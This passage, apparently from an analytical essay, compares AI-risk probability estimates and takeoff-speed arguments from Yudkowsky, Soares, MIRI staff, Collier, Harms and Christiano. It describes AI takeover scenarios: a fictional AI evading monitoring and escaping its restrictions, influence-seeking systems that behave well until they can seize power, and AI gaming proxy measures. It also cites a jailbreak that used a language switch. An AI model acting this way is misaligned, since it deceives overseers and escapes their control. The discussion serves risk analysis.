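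The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole method. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but called a mixed track record "the price of entry" for anyone doing original work on a new subject. Most other people have no comparable list of failures because they never made big claims. Ngo thought readers should take Yudkowsky's ideas very seriously and correct for the overconfidence, and he gave an example of how little the correction might matter. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else in the field thinks them 10% likely, halving his figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight yields an overall probability of about 20%. That is double the rest of the field's estimate, but a factor of two is small next to the other uncertainties in deciding which research to fund.

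Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that some decisions depend on the number far more than that. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic that would also kill everyone matters in only one future out of 10,000, so that work loses almost all its value. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value. Garfinkel similarly distinguished whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, which he didn't dispute, from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. Ngo's defence is persuasive on the first question. On the second, Ngo and Shah both thought Yudkowsky's numbers were too high, but they disagreed about how much that should matter to anyone using them.

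## Nate Soares and other MIRI staff

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build a superintelligent AI, but soon shifted its focus to the dangers of building one. Nate Soares joined in 2014, became executive director in 2015 and is now its president.

Soares and his colleagues share much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, but they have rarely put numbers on it. Two of the figures people quote when discussing MIRI's views are one person's impressions of what a group believed. The staff have said more about takeoff, and what they say has changed somewhat since 2018.

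### Two second-hand figures

Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI before Soares. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), he corrected two popular blog posts by Tim Urban, who had placed the people worried about AI on an "Anxious Avenue". Muehlhauser thought Urban had made them sound too optimistic. He wrote that many of them were roughly 65–85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction.

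He was describing a loose group of worried thinkers wider than MIRI's staff, and he didn't say where he stood. The range also applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. He mentioned another researcher who put the chance of really good outcomes at about 65%, and thought a 35% chance of extinction was reason enough to fund hundreds of scientists.

Muehlhauser thought AI would get from human level to superintelligence mostly or entirely by improving itself. But he objected to Urban's story of an AI that became vastly more intelligent than people in 90 minutes, because much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and even a one-second experiment is slow for a computer.

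Muehlhauser's main reason for worry depended little on takeoff happening within minutes or days. He imagined a security expert who must make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack within three years, or the Earth will be destroyed. The expert says it can't be done because nobody designed Windows to be secure in that way and no team could rebuild it in time. He succeeds only because other people have already spent decades working on a different system. Muehlhauser suspected that most early designs for general AI would be like Windows. If so, a three-year takeoff would be little safer than a three-week one unless the groundwork already existed.

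In a footnote added in October 2017, after he had left MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote that his own models of the problem were still "pretty pessimistic", but that he gave substantial weight to other people's views, which were often more optimistic. He didn't give a number, but his position differs from Yudkowsky's, since anyone who gives real weight to optimists' views can't be nearly certain of catastrophe.

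The other figure dates from 2019, when a researcher whom some people had been calling an optimist about AI wrote in an online discussion that a median estimate of around 50% among MIRI's researchers wouldn't be surprising. The researcher thought the people using that label held beliefs like that, and expected to count as a pessimist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute even with an estimate of 5%. The 50% figure was a guess, and nobody had polled MIRI's staff, so comparing it with Muehlhauser's 65–85% doesn't show that MIRI's researchers had become less worried.

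### Soares and Bensinger on takeoff, 2018–2019

Christiano and AI Impacts both published arguments against a sudden takeoff in 2018. Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, posted some quick reactions from Yudkowsky and Soares.

Soares said that people who attributed a belief in "discontinuity" to him had usually misunderstood him. He was mainly claiming that different teams would build AI in different ways and that some of the resulting systems would improve very steeply when they first started to work, not that an AI would leap forward in the middle of its training. He thought Google's search engine must have improved this steeply when it went from not working to working a little. His other example was AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, which DeepMind made by taking apart the older design and rebuilding it. AlphaZero learned much faster than AlphaGo would have with a bit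 more training. He thought a new system would sometimes "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon".

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that a discontinuity normally meant one system doing much better than the one before it. Soares did expect a discontinuity by that definition. His complaint about the label was fair, but in 2018 he still thought that takeoff could be very fast and could begin with a new system far ahead of its predecessors.

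In 2019, someone asked whether anyone had rebutted Christiano's essay. Bensinger answered that MIRI's staff were the most prominent proponents of fast takeoff and hadn't found time to write a thorough reply. The lack of one didn't mean that Soares, Yudkowsky and others now agreed with Christiano or thought the disagreement unimportant.

So MIRI had not given up on fast takeoff after 2018. Bensinger treated the dispute as important, which is in slight tension with the later claim that speed hardly matters. But a view on takeoff can matter for reasons other than the total risk, since it affects which research is worth doing and how much warning to expect. Bensinger didn't say that a slower takeoff would have made anyone at MIRI more hopeful.

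### Soares's 77%

Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) contains the clearest numerical estimate from a MIRI staff member other than Yudkowsky. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. A short version of his estimate multiplied three probabilities, each assuming the previous claims were true, and Soares supplied his own probabilities.

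| Claim | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build and afford advanced AI that plans strategically | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed dangerous systems disempower humanity, causing an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% |

Carlsmith and Soares disagreed far less about when such AI would arrive than about what would happen afterwards. Given the first claim, Carlsmith's probabilities for the other two claims multiply to 7%, and Soares's to about 90%. Soares's estimates left a 23% chance of survival, but 15 of those percentage points came from the possibility that nobody could build such AI by 2070. He would have given humanity much better odds if such AI arrived after that.

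Soares called these figures quick and dirty and thought 77% was probably too low, partly because he distrusts estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of premises. He didn't split any of his three probabilities by takeoff speed, but speed was part of his reasoning for the second and third.

Soares expected alignment to be too hard to finish in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable AI and somebody, perhaps another team, deploying one, though he did not expect it to be harder than every other technical problem people have solved. Extending that period would take more international coordination than he thought possible. Carlsmith expected years of useful work, with help from weaker AI, on systems already advanced enough to show the real problem. A slower takeoff would therefore have weakened one of Soares's reasons for pessimism, though perhaps not by much, because competition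 between companies can keep the period short even if AI improves slowly.

On the third claim, he doubted that AI would do a trillion dollars of damage without killing everyone. He thought small improvements in the quality of an AI's thinking could suddenly change what it could do. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for some project that a million hours by fourteen-year-olds would complete. Developers might spend a long time moving an AI from a rat's level to a monkey's, and then pass the dangerous threshold in a weekend. He expected few mid-sized disasters to warn people.

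Even if such a disaster came, Soares expected governments not to learn from it. Like Yudkowsky, he pointed to Covid, and bet that it wouldn't lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought there would be an enormous backlash if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. He cited the strong reactions to much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

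A gradual takeoff would address only the first of these worries, by making middling disasters more likely, but it would not stop civilisation from ignoring them. Soares's pessimistic account of slow takeoffs dates from 2021, before the book's critics asked for one.

### What Soares said in 2025

In October 2025 Spencer Greenberg interviewed Soares for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* and asked how central self-improving AI was to his thesis. "It's not central at all," Soares answered. He still thought it plausible that AI could learn to automate AI research, with everything happening over the following month. But he found this less plausible for modern systems, which he called "giant messes" that the AI may understand no better than people do.

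He also admitted that ten years earlier he would not have predicted that one AI could do as many things as ChatGPT without being much smarter. Since generality had turned out to come by degrees, he no longer thought superintelligence had to arrive on a single day. This was a noticeable change from 2018, when he had emphasised new systems that might overtake all human knowledge in an afternoon.

Soares's view of the danger did not soften. In 2025 he told Greenberg that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like today's methods and understanding, would be a death sentence. His estimate of 77% four years earlier included a chance that the technology would not exist by 2070, and without that it was already about 90%. Even the 90% allowed for people being able to build such AI and choosing not to deploy it, while the 2025 statement assumes that somebody has built it. He may have become somewhat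 more pessimistic in those four years, but the two statements are too different to show by how much.

When Greenberg asked what he had learned from years of alignment research, Soares gave several pieces of bad news, none of which depends on how long takeoff lasts. The main one was that the rest of AI had moved much faster than alignment research. The world had also never rallied behind alignment, despite MIRI's workshops for eminent mathematicians. Even in simplified mathematical models, it had proved hard to design an AI that would let people correct its goals. And in the early 2010s, he had still thought that AI might take a form whose reasoning people could read.

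Most of his remaining hope was that humanity would back off from building superintelligence. He gave no probability for that, so "death sentence" is not an estimate of the overall chance that people die from AI.

### The book and the claim that speed doesn't matter

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its central claim is that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly today's understanding of AI (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes this as the one easy prediction Yudkowsky and Soares make about a technology whose near future is very hard to foresee.

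Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives modern AI drives nobody asked for, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar that now makes them ill. A sufficiently capable AI with such drives would use the world's resources for its own purposes, and people would die as a side effect. That year, MIRI's staff also made a case for extinction risk in *The Problem*, which is shorter than the book. They wrote that recent progress seemed to have brought within reach AI that can do anything a human can, which is a view about timelines rather than takeoff.

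In an online supplement, the authors answered the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably". They returned to Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees and added that nobody knows what made humans so much more capable, so nobody can tell how close an AI is to a similar threshold. They thought it "decently likely" that an AI would improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed.

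They went on to write that "takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome". They argued that it does affect how soon people need to act, because crossing a threshold might leave almost no time to respond once the danger is obvious. As an example of sudden progress, they noted that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to get the rest of the way.

*What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*, another page of the supplement, covers the gradual case. The authors could imagine a feedback loop starting within six months, or the field stalling for six years until somebody had a new insight that took six more years to mature. They argued that either way AI would keep improving, people could not keep up, and power would pass to the machines. Once any collection of AIs could take the planet's resources, the future would go badly unless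 something in that collection cared deeply about people.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore put the risk close to 100% at either speed. This is consistent, but their case for near-certainty must then hold for slow takeoffs without relying on a fast one, and critics attacked that point directly.

### Collier's review and Harms's reply

Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* (2025). She originally called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing" for everything that came after it in the book, and Max Harms responded to that wording. The published version refers to fast takeoff instead. Collier writes that the authors barely explain fast takeoff, let alone defend it, though it is central to their belief that extinction is nearly inevitable.

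Some history supported Collier's view. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and it had already spent years there. After seeing an earlier draft, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagreed, because without some radical discontinuity she found it very hard to believe either that doom was certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. A reviewer for Lawfare had a related doubt, and wrote that the authors had not settled what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over.

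Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that most of the book's argument has nothing to do with takeoff. Harms argued that even without an intelligence explosion, AI can become far more capable than people, developers can fail to control its aims, and strange aims can make it deadly. In Harms's view, only the claim that humanity gets one try could plausibly depend on speed. Harms thought an explosion was at least somewhat likely, but considered catastrophe the most likely outcome even if AI improved relatively slowly.

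In the fictional takeover in the middle of the book, a company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable starts to think in ways that the company's monitoring tools cannot track, finds a way around its restrictions and takes over the world within months. It considers improving itself, but holds back because it cannot make sure that a smarter version would share its goals. As Harms points out, there is no intelligence explosion until Sable already controls the planet. The authors deliberately left out an earlier one to show that their argument didn't need it.

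In a comment on Harms's post, Collier agreed that "FOOM" had been the wrong word. She narrowed her claim to say that the book still needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems, because Sable gains the ability and the desire to escape overnight. One commenter replied that the story relies on three technical advances, each similar to those separating one generation of real models from the next, and that earlier versions of Sable had already tried and failed to escape. Another agreed that Sable's new way of thinking makes its abilities jump and the monitoring fail at the same time, but argued that an update could scramble an AI's reasoning just as badly without making it more capable. Monitoring might therefore fail suddenly even if capabilities grew smoothly.

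Collier then asked why the lessons from models that people have already studied would not help to contain Sable, if Sable is only a stronger version of them. The reply was that safeguards have often failed to carry over to new situations. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse to explain how to make methamphetamine, and users later got the instructions by asking in Portuguese. Collier thought most failures so far came from companies that had other priorities and could have fixed the problem if they had tried. If so, the failures reflect institutional carelessness more than an impossible technical problem, and the carelessness may be easier to change.

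### The "only one shot" argument under gradual progress

Yudkowsky made a version of this argument before the book. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote of the "first critical try" at alignment. He said he wasn't claiming that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thought people would get neither.

The argument starts from the claim that AI will eventually be able to take control of the world even if people resist. It doesn't matter whether AI takes a week or twenty years to get there. One commenter compared this to chess, where a human and a computer together used to beat a computer alone, but the human now only gets in the way. If the same happens everywhere, humans will eventually lose control even if progress is gradual.

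Collier doubted that this point has to come. Whether an AI can take over depends on its opponents as well as on its intelligence, and its opponents will have AI too. Some of the necessary work may also be slow however intelligent the AI is. Biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that an AI could design the weapons in such stories without many rounds of real experiments. She expected a wide range of ability at which AI would be better than human experts but still unable to defeat humanity alone. These are good reasons to think that the danger might come later than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, or that defences might keep up, though they don't show that defences will keep up indefinitely.

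The next step in the argument is that if an AI can take over and wants to, failure is permanent. Harms wrote that the "It" of the title is by definition a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier objected that this assumes the conclusion, since a misaligned superintelligence might not be able to take over. She is right that a definition can't show that such an AI will exist. But if one ever exists, nobody gets to try again, and Harms needs only that. In this sense Collier's published claim that continuous progress gives people "more than one shot at the goal" is mistaken, because the extra attempts are at easier goals.

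A different commenter disputed the idea that there would be any single "It". If people gradually got better at genetically engineering their children, the new generations would eventually be superior in every way and hold most of the wealth and power, but nobody could point to the day somebody built "the superhuman". The commenter argued that AI might take over the running of the world in the same way, one deployment at a time, with people correcting mistakes as they went.

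This is a better objection than the one about speed because, if it holds, no critical try ever happens. But it depends heavily on mistakes staying correctable, since many tries are safer only if people can survive the failed ones. Another commenter pointed out that people in the same discussion were already objecting to a ban on AI development because so much of the stock market depended on AI, which had not been true five years earlier. People may lose the ability to turn back long before any AI seizes anything. If control passes in many steps, several may be irreversible, and their small risks add up.

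Suppose, however, that there is one critical try. As Christiano argues, people can still learn from what comes before it, and this is the main way gradual progress reduces the risk. To take invented numbers, researchers might have a 5% chance of aligning the first AI that could take over if they had never seen anything like it, and a 60% chance if they had spent ten years working with slightly weaker ones. Those ten years would reduce the risk from 95% to 40%, even though researchers would have only one try in either case.

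Harms agreed that a long period with weaker AI would help, and wanted the world to slow down partly for that reason. But he saw two ways it might not help enough. An AI that has no chance of taking over has little use for plotting, so the first one to plot seriously might also be the first that could succeed. The problem might also be too hard to solve in the time available. On this second point, one commenter said that if each generation's fixes get people halfway to a safe system, and each new generation brings fresh problems, people could make progress every year and still not be ready.

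These are reasons to expect failure, but they don't make it certain. In reply to Collier, Harms wrote that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that superintelligence would kill everyone. He thought it might be easy to predict that a godlike AI with the wrong goals would destroy humanity, but much harder to know how good alignment research would be when somebody first built one. Harms had already written that he and some others at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky, though he gave no number.

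Collier said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. The difference between likely and inevitable doom mattered to her because it changes which policies make sense. If doom is inevitable, the only sensible policy is to stop everyone from building superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. If doom is only likely, people have to weigh the risks of different plans, including plans that use weaker AI to help control stronger AI.

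## Paul Christiano

Christiano is the best-known defender of gradual takeoff among people who work on AI risk. He ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which looks for ways to align future machine learning systems. He already expected a gradual takeoff when he wrote his main essay on the subject in 2018, and his confidence in it changed little over the next few years. His estimate of the danger also seems to have changed little. He published figures of 10% in 2019 and 46% in 2023, but they measure different things, so they don't show that his estimate rose.

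### The 2018 essay

In February 2018 Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, the essay that contains the doubling test. He wrote that the two sides mostly agree about what a superintelligent AI could do and disagree about what happens before anyone builds one. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, while people who expected a fast takeoff thought something would make weaker systems much less useful. He therefore said a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner.

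The disagreement matters for planning. Christiano pictured people building the first very powerful AI in a world where "everything is already going crazy". He thought the other side pictured a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Christiano's basic argument is that a somewhat worse AI should come before any extremely powerful one, because worse versions of things are easier to build, and that the worse AI would have almost as big an effect on the world. He thought this kind of reasoning had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But people had very good arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to be a sudden jump. He said that arguments anywhere near as strong would do much to persuade him to expect one from AI, and that he hadn't found any.

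Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If the last AI before human-level AI is like a chimpanzee, it won't be very useful, and takeoff will probably be fast. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, or for the other abilities that let groups of people outcompete groups of chimpanzees, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness at every stage. He therefore thought the last AI before human-level AI would be nothing like a chimpanzee, and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

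Christiano answered several other arguments by pointing to a worse system that would come first. He argued that an AI that improves itself slowly would precede one that improves itself quickly, and that before somebody got a startling result by scaling up a trained model, somebody else would scale up a worse one. These replies show that a weaker system will exist but not that it will matter much, and Yudkowsky rejected that further step.

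Christiano ended his essay by saying that he probably didn't yet understand the main intuitions behind fast takeoff, and asked people to explain them. The essay still persuaded many readers, while Christiano's own view of takeoff speed hardly changed. Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he and many others had become more sceptical of the classic arguments for AI risk over the previous two or three years, and that Christiano's essay seemed to have been pretty influential.

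### How sure he was

In 2021 a critic asked Christiano why he was so confident that progress would be smooth. Christiano answered that he was "at like 30%" on a fast takeoff by the doubling test, and at perhaps 10–20% on the more extreme world Yudkowsky describes. He didn't consider these numbers confident. He gave similar probabilities to several other strange futures, including one with no explosive growth and one in which a single power halts economic growth before output has doubled in four years. The following year, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

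Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but he still expected it to be over quickly. In a December 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked him how long it would take to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. Christiano's best guess was one to five years. He thought Yudkowsky might say a month, and that his own estimate was on the long side for people who worry about alignment.

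He based this on how fast AI gets cheaper, with the cost of a given result halving in roughly a year. This makes little difference while AI does a small part of the world's work. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't become much more useful when its neural network costs half as much to run. Once AI can replace workers and researchers, halving its cost is more like doubling the workforce. Christiano expected some bottlenecks, but he still thought further improvements in hardware and software would have enormous effects.

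In early 2023 Christiano argued that events were already favouring the gradual view, under which general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Under the fast view they will earn less, but how much less is unspecified. He suggested spreading the fast view's probability of takeoff evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. He guessed that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, two factors of ten above the bottom. A third of the range would then have passed without a takeoff, so the odds should move towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, two-thirds of the range would have passed and the factor would be 3.

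A commenter who expected a fast takeoff said that Christiano had invented this prediction and attributed it to him. The commenter thought today's language models weren't even an early form of general AI, so his belief in fast takeoff had no bearing on how much revenue he expected from them. He added that translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and that anyone could have foreseen that ordinary software would take a billion dollars' worth of such work. Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that weaker AI won't transform the world first, and so must expect its revenue to stop rising at some point. He asked the commenter where that point was.

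The commenter has a point about the first billion, which was weak evidence for either side. The later increases are harder to dismiss. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. If Christiano started from 30% and applied his own rule, his probability of a fast takeoff would now be about 12.5%. He hasn't stated that figure himself, and someone who always expected revenue growth to stop between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would have no reason to update yet.

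### How a gradual takeoff goes wrong

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how people could lose control of AI even if they can watch it improving for years. It describes one failure that happens slowly and another that ends in a sudden collapse.

The slow catastrophe happens because AI is better at pursuing goals people can measure than the goals they really have. Suppose somebody wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try different messages on him and keep the ones that work. They can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick test would show whether they had succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it makes the first kind of task much easier but helps far less with the second. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and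 the AI might do this by hiding the force's failures. Companies might increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators.

People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures, which would work for a while. But as the world became more complicated, they would need AI to choose the measures too, and eventually human intentions would have little influence over where society was going. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would soon fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

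The sudden collapse comes from AI that seeks influence. During training, developers test a huge number of slightly different systems and keep the ones that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because pleasing its developers is a good way to gain more of it. If developers favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.

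These systems would be useful and well behaved for as long as people could stop them. Occasionally some would fail, such as an automated company that took its customers' money and disappeared. If people dealt with the small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more. Meanwhile, society would come to depend on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, an AI that wanted influence would gain more from a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. A war or a serious cyberattack might set off the first failures, which would trigger others.

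Neither story requires a jump in what AI can do. In the second, AI systems improve smoothly for years, then abruptly change their behaviour because their situation has changed. Christiano told his critic in 2021 that he was predicting smooth growth in AI's performance, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually".

In his 2019 essay, Christiano wrote that both problems are worse when progress is fast and that a fast takeoff "can be a key risk factor", but added, "I'm scared even if we have several years." He expected essentially the same problems to arise in a fast enough takeoff, but inside one AI laboratory instead of across the whole economy.

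Christiano repeated his account of a gradual catastrophe in 2021. In *AMA*, an online question session, he had to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and explain why. His best guess was that companies weren't following even the best safety practices of their time, and that everything drifted further off course while "everyone is yelling about it". Watchdogs would have pretty good arguments that things were going badly, but institutions would fix only the most obvious problems and fail to deal with the slightly less obvious ones. He gave Filan a similar picture later that year, comparing humanity to a very rich man who gives orders to his subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out who to hold responsible.

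Hanson doubted this kind of story. In an interview that Rohin Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, Hanson said that many researchers had moved away from sudden takeoff and now worried that AI would be like an agent who is much cleverer than his employer. Economists have studied that problem at length, and Hanson said they usually find that the employer's losses are limited, even when the agent is smarter. Shah found it hard to believe that this would hold for perfectly rational agents, and had found few papers on the question when he looked.

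Christiano gave Filan two reasons to think AI would be different from a bad employee. An employer can hire someone else, but there may be nobody else to hire if AI does almost everything more cheaply than people can. An employer can also call the police, but Christiano imagined ten billion people living alongside a hundred billion AI systems that do nearly all the work and run most of the armies. If those systems turned out to have different goals from people, they could stop people from replacing them. This answers Hanson fairly well if people have already handed over that much, but it's less clear that they would keep handing over more after seeing the early failures.

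### Ten per cent in 2019

The earliest of these risk figures comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019. Christiano said that AI alignment was "like 10% doominess", and explained that this meant failing to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation. This figure is the chance of failure multiplied by the share of the future's value that a failure would destroy, so it isn't the same as a 10% chance of takeover. It could reflect a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half.

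He was also estimating the risk of a narrow kind of failure, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to. He left out most other dangers from AI. He said he had made up the number, that the true figure was below 50%, and that it was above 10% if AI came soon.

Christiano was more hopeful than MIRI's researchers because he saw "lots of saving throws", a term from role-playing games for dice rolls that let a player escape harm. He thought there might be no serious alignment problem, though he put the odds at about two to one that there was. If there was one, people might deal with it as it came up, or solve it on paper in advance, which he gave at least a one-in-three chance. If they couldn't solve it, they might decide not to build the dangerous systems. He also thought that even an unaligned AI was "probably not that bad", though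 he said this last possibility contributed little to his optimism.

The interviewers asked Christiano how his estimate would change if AI built with anything like current techniques turned out to be impossible to align. He still wouldn't be as pessimistic as MIRI, because people might refuse to destroy the world once somebody could show them the problem. He would get closer to MIRI's estimate only if the problem was hopelessly hard and nobody would ever have better evidence of it than they had in 2019. Takeoff speed probably affects his estimate mostly indirectly, through the evidence people get. A gradual takeoff gives them more chances to catch an AI behaving well in order to betray them later, which was one of the things he said would change his mind.

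Christiano also gave a weaker argument for a low number, that few things can each reduce the value of the future by 10%, because otherwise hardly any value would be left. A hundred such things would leave about one part in 38,000. Readers of the Alignment Newsletter objected that this argument is about where most of the expected value lies, not what is likely to happen. One compared it to falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the expected value lies in the cases where there happens to be a net at the bottom, so it makes sense to plan for those, but the person will almost certainly die. The objection is right, so any good reasons Christiano has for putting the risk near 10% have to come from the saving throws.

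### Later estimates

Christiano used the same measure in December 2021, when he told Filan that failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. In 2022 he replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* with a post that began with nineteen points of agreement. In a comment on that post, he said the chance of humanity losing control of the universe in this way was closer to 20% than to 99.99%, and he thought extinction was a little less likely.

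Christiano (2023) published separate estimates in *My views on “doom”* because people kept misquoting him. He gave an AI takeover a 22% chance and wrote that it "may not even be an objectively terrible future".

Christiano wouldn't describe all the deaths covered by his 20% figure as "from AI", since some would come from war or terrorism, but he doubted that the distinction would comfort most people. His 46% figure also included people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments while technology changed very quickly.

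Only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his job. He advised readers not to defer to it, and definitely not to defer to the rest. (Richard Ngo, who replied with similar figures, guessed that they were similar mostly because such numbers contain so little information.)

| Date | What Christiano was estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Expected loss of the future's value from failing to align AI | About 10% |
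| December 2021 | The same | 10–20% |
| 2022 | Humanity loses control to AI | Nearer 20% than 99.99% |
| April 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | 15% |
| April 2023 | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years | 46% |
| After April 2023 | Humans irreversibly lose control of AI systems | 10–20% |

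The last entry is his reply to a reader who had seen a tweet giving his p(doom) as 50% and wondered whether new evidence had changed his mind or this was the usual day-to-day variation. Christiano thought the 50% was instead his estimate of irreversible damage, although the tweet gave it as the probability of AI killing everyone. He was "still guessing" 10–20% for loss of control, and added that he should probably think harder about that estimate and revise it, but had no idea in which direction.

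Christiano doesn't seem to have published another set of risk estimates between then and December 2026. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later in 2023, *Paul Christiano – Preventing an AI Takeover*, he put the chance of advanced AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, but these figures don't measure how dangerous it would be.

### Whether his estimate rose

Christiano was answering different questions when he gave estimates of 10% in 2019 and 22% in 2023. The 2023 estimate most comparable to the 2019 one is his 15% for AI that humans build. In 2019 he said he only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligent systems in at least as good a position as people had been in, so whatever those systems built was a separate problem. If a takeover would destroy two-thirds of the future's value, a 15% chance of one gives an expected loss of 10%. The two-thirds is hypothetical, but it shows that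 he could have given both the 10% and the 15% without changing his mind.

Even a real rise from 10% to 20% in Christiano's estimate would be hard to detect. He might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, and each step up doubles the odds. A rise from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles them, from 1:9 to 1:4, so it is a little larger than one of his daily steps and well within the full range. Halving and doubling the odds behind his 15% gives a range of about 8% to 26%, which includes every estimate of misalignment or takeover in the table. He may be steadier on this question than on others, since it's the one he works on. But in 2019 he told AI Impacts that his views varied more from one day to the next than they really changed.

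He also admitted in that interview that he sometimes anchors on numbers he has given before. He joked that if someone reminded him he had once said 85%, he would probably answer 82%. His figures from 2019 to 2023 may therefore agree partly because he remembered his earlier answers.

Christiano's worry may have grown a little. In early 2023 he said he had doubled, from 25% to 50%, his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world. His timelines also seem to have shortened. In 2021 he gave a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI would speed up most of what people do and start taking over most jobs, and a 25% chance that it would within twenty. Those chances are lower than the ones he gave Patel for 2030 and 2040, although the two sets may not describe the same milestone. He had said in 2019 that the risk was higher if AI came soon, so shorter timelines should have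 raised his risk estimate somewhat, while the evidence for slow takeoff that he saw in AI's revenue should have lowered it. The published numbers are too rough to show either effect.

### How much of the 22% depends on speed

Christiano has never published separate risks for fast and slow takeoff, but his other estimates limit what they could be. Suppose he still gives fast takeoff a 30% chance, as he did in 2021, and would put the risk of AI takeover at 50% if takeoff is fast. Fast takeoff then contributes 0.3 × 50%, or 15 points, of his 22% overall risk of AI takeover. The other 7 points have to come from slow takeoff, which would be 70% likely, so the risk if takeoff is slow is 7/0.7, or 10%.

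The result depends heavily on the assumption that a fast takeoff carries a 50% risk. If that risk were only 30%, the risk in a slow takeoff would be almost 19%, and speed would matter much less. If it were 70%, the risk in a slow takeoff would be just 1.4%, which is hard to reconcile with an essay about how frightening slow takeoffs are. The two inputs also come from different years, and he would probably have given slightly different numbers on another day.

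Under the 50% assumption, if his revenue argument lowered the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 12.5%, his total would fall from 22% to 15%. Nobody could distinguish that drop from the ordinary variation in his estimates. Even certainty of a slow takeoff would lower his total by only 12 points, to 10%.

Prevention makes a bigger difference. Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at 15%, but at 50% if nobody tries to avoid it. Prevention depends partly on takeoff speed, because a slow takeoff gives people more time to work on it. But Christiano was very unsure how hard the problem would be. When a commenter put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if efforts to prevent it proved inadequate, he said he had little sympathy for such confidence, or for confidence that the problem would be easy. He added that someone who was sure the problem was real and hard to fix might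 reasonably double his takeover figures. That would raise the 22% to 44% without any change in how long takeoff lasts.

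## Joe Carlsmith

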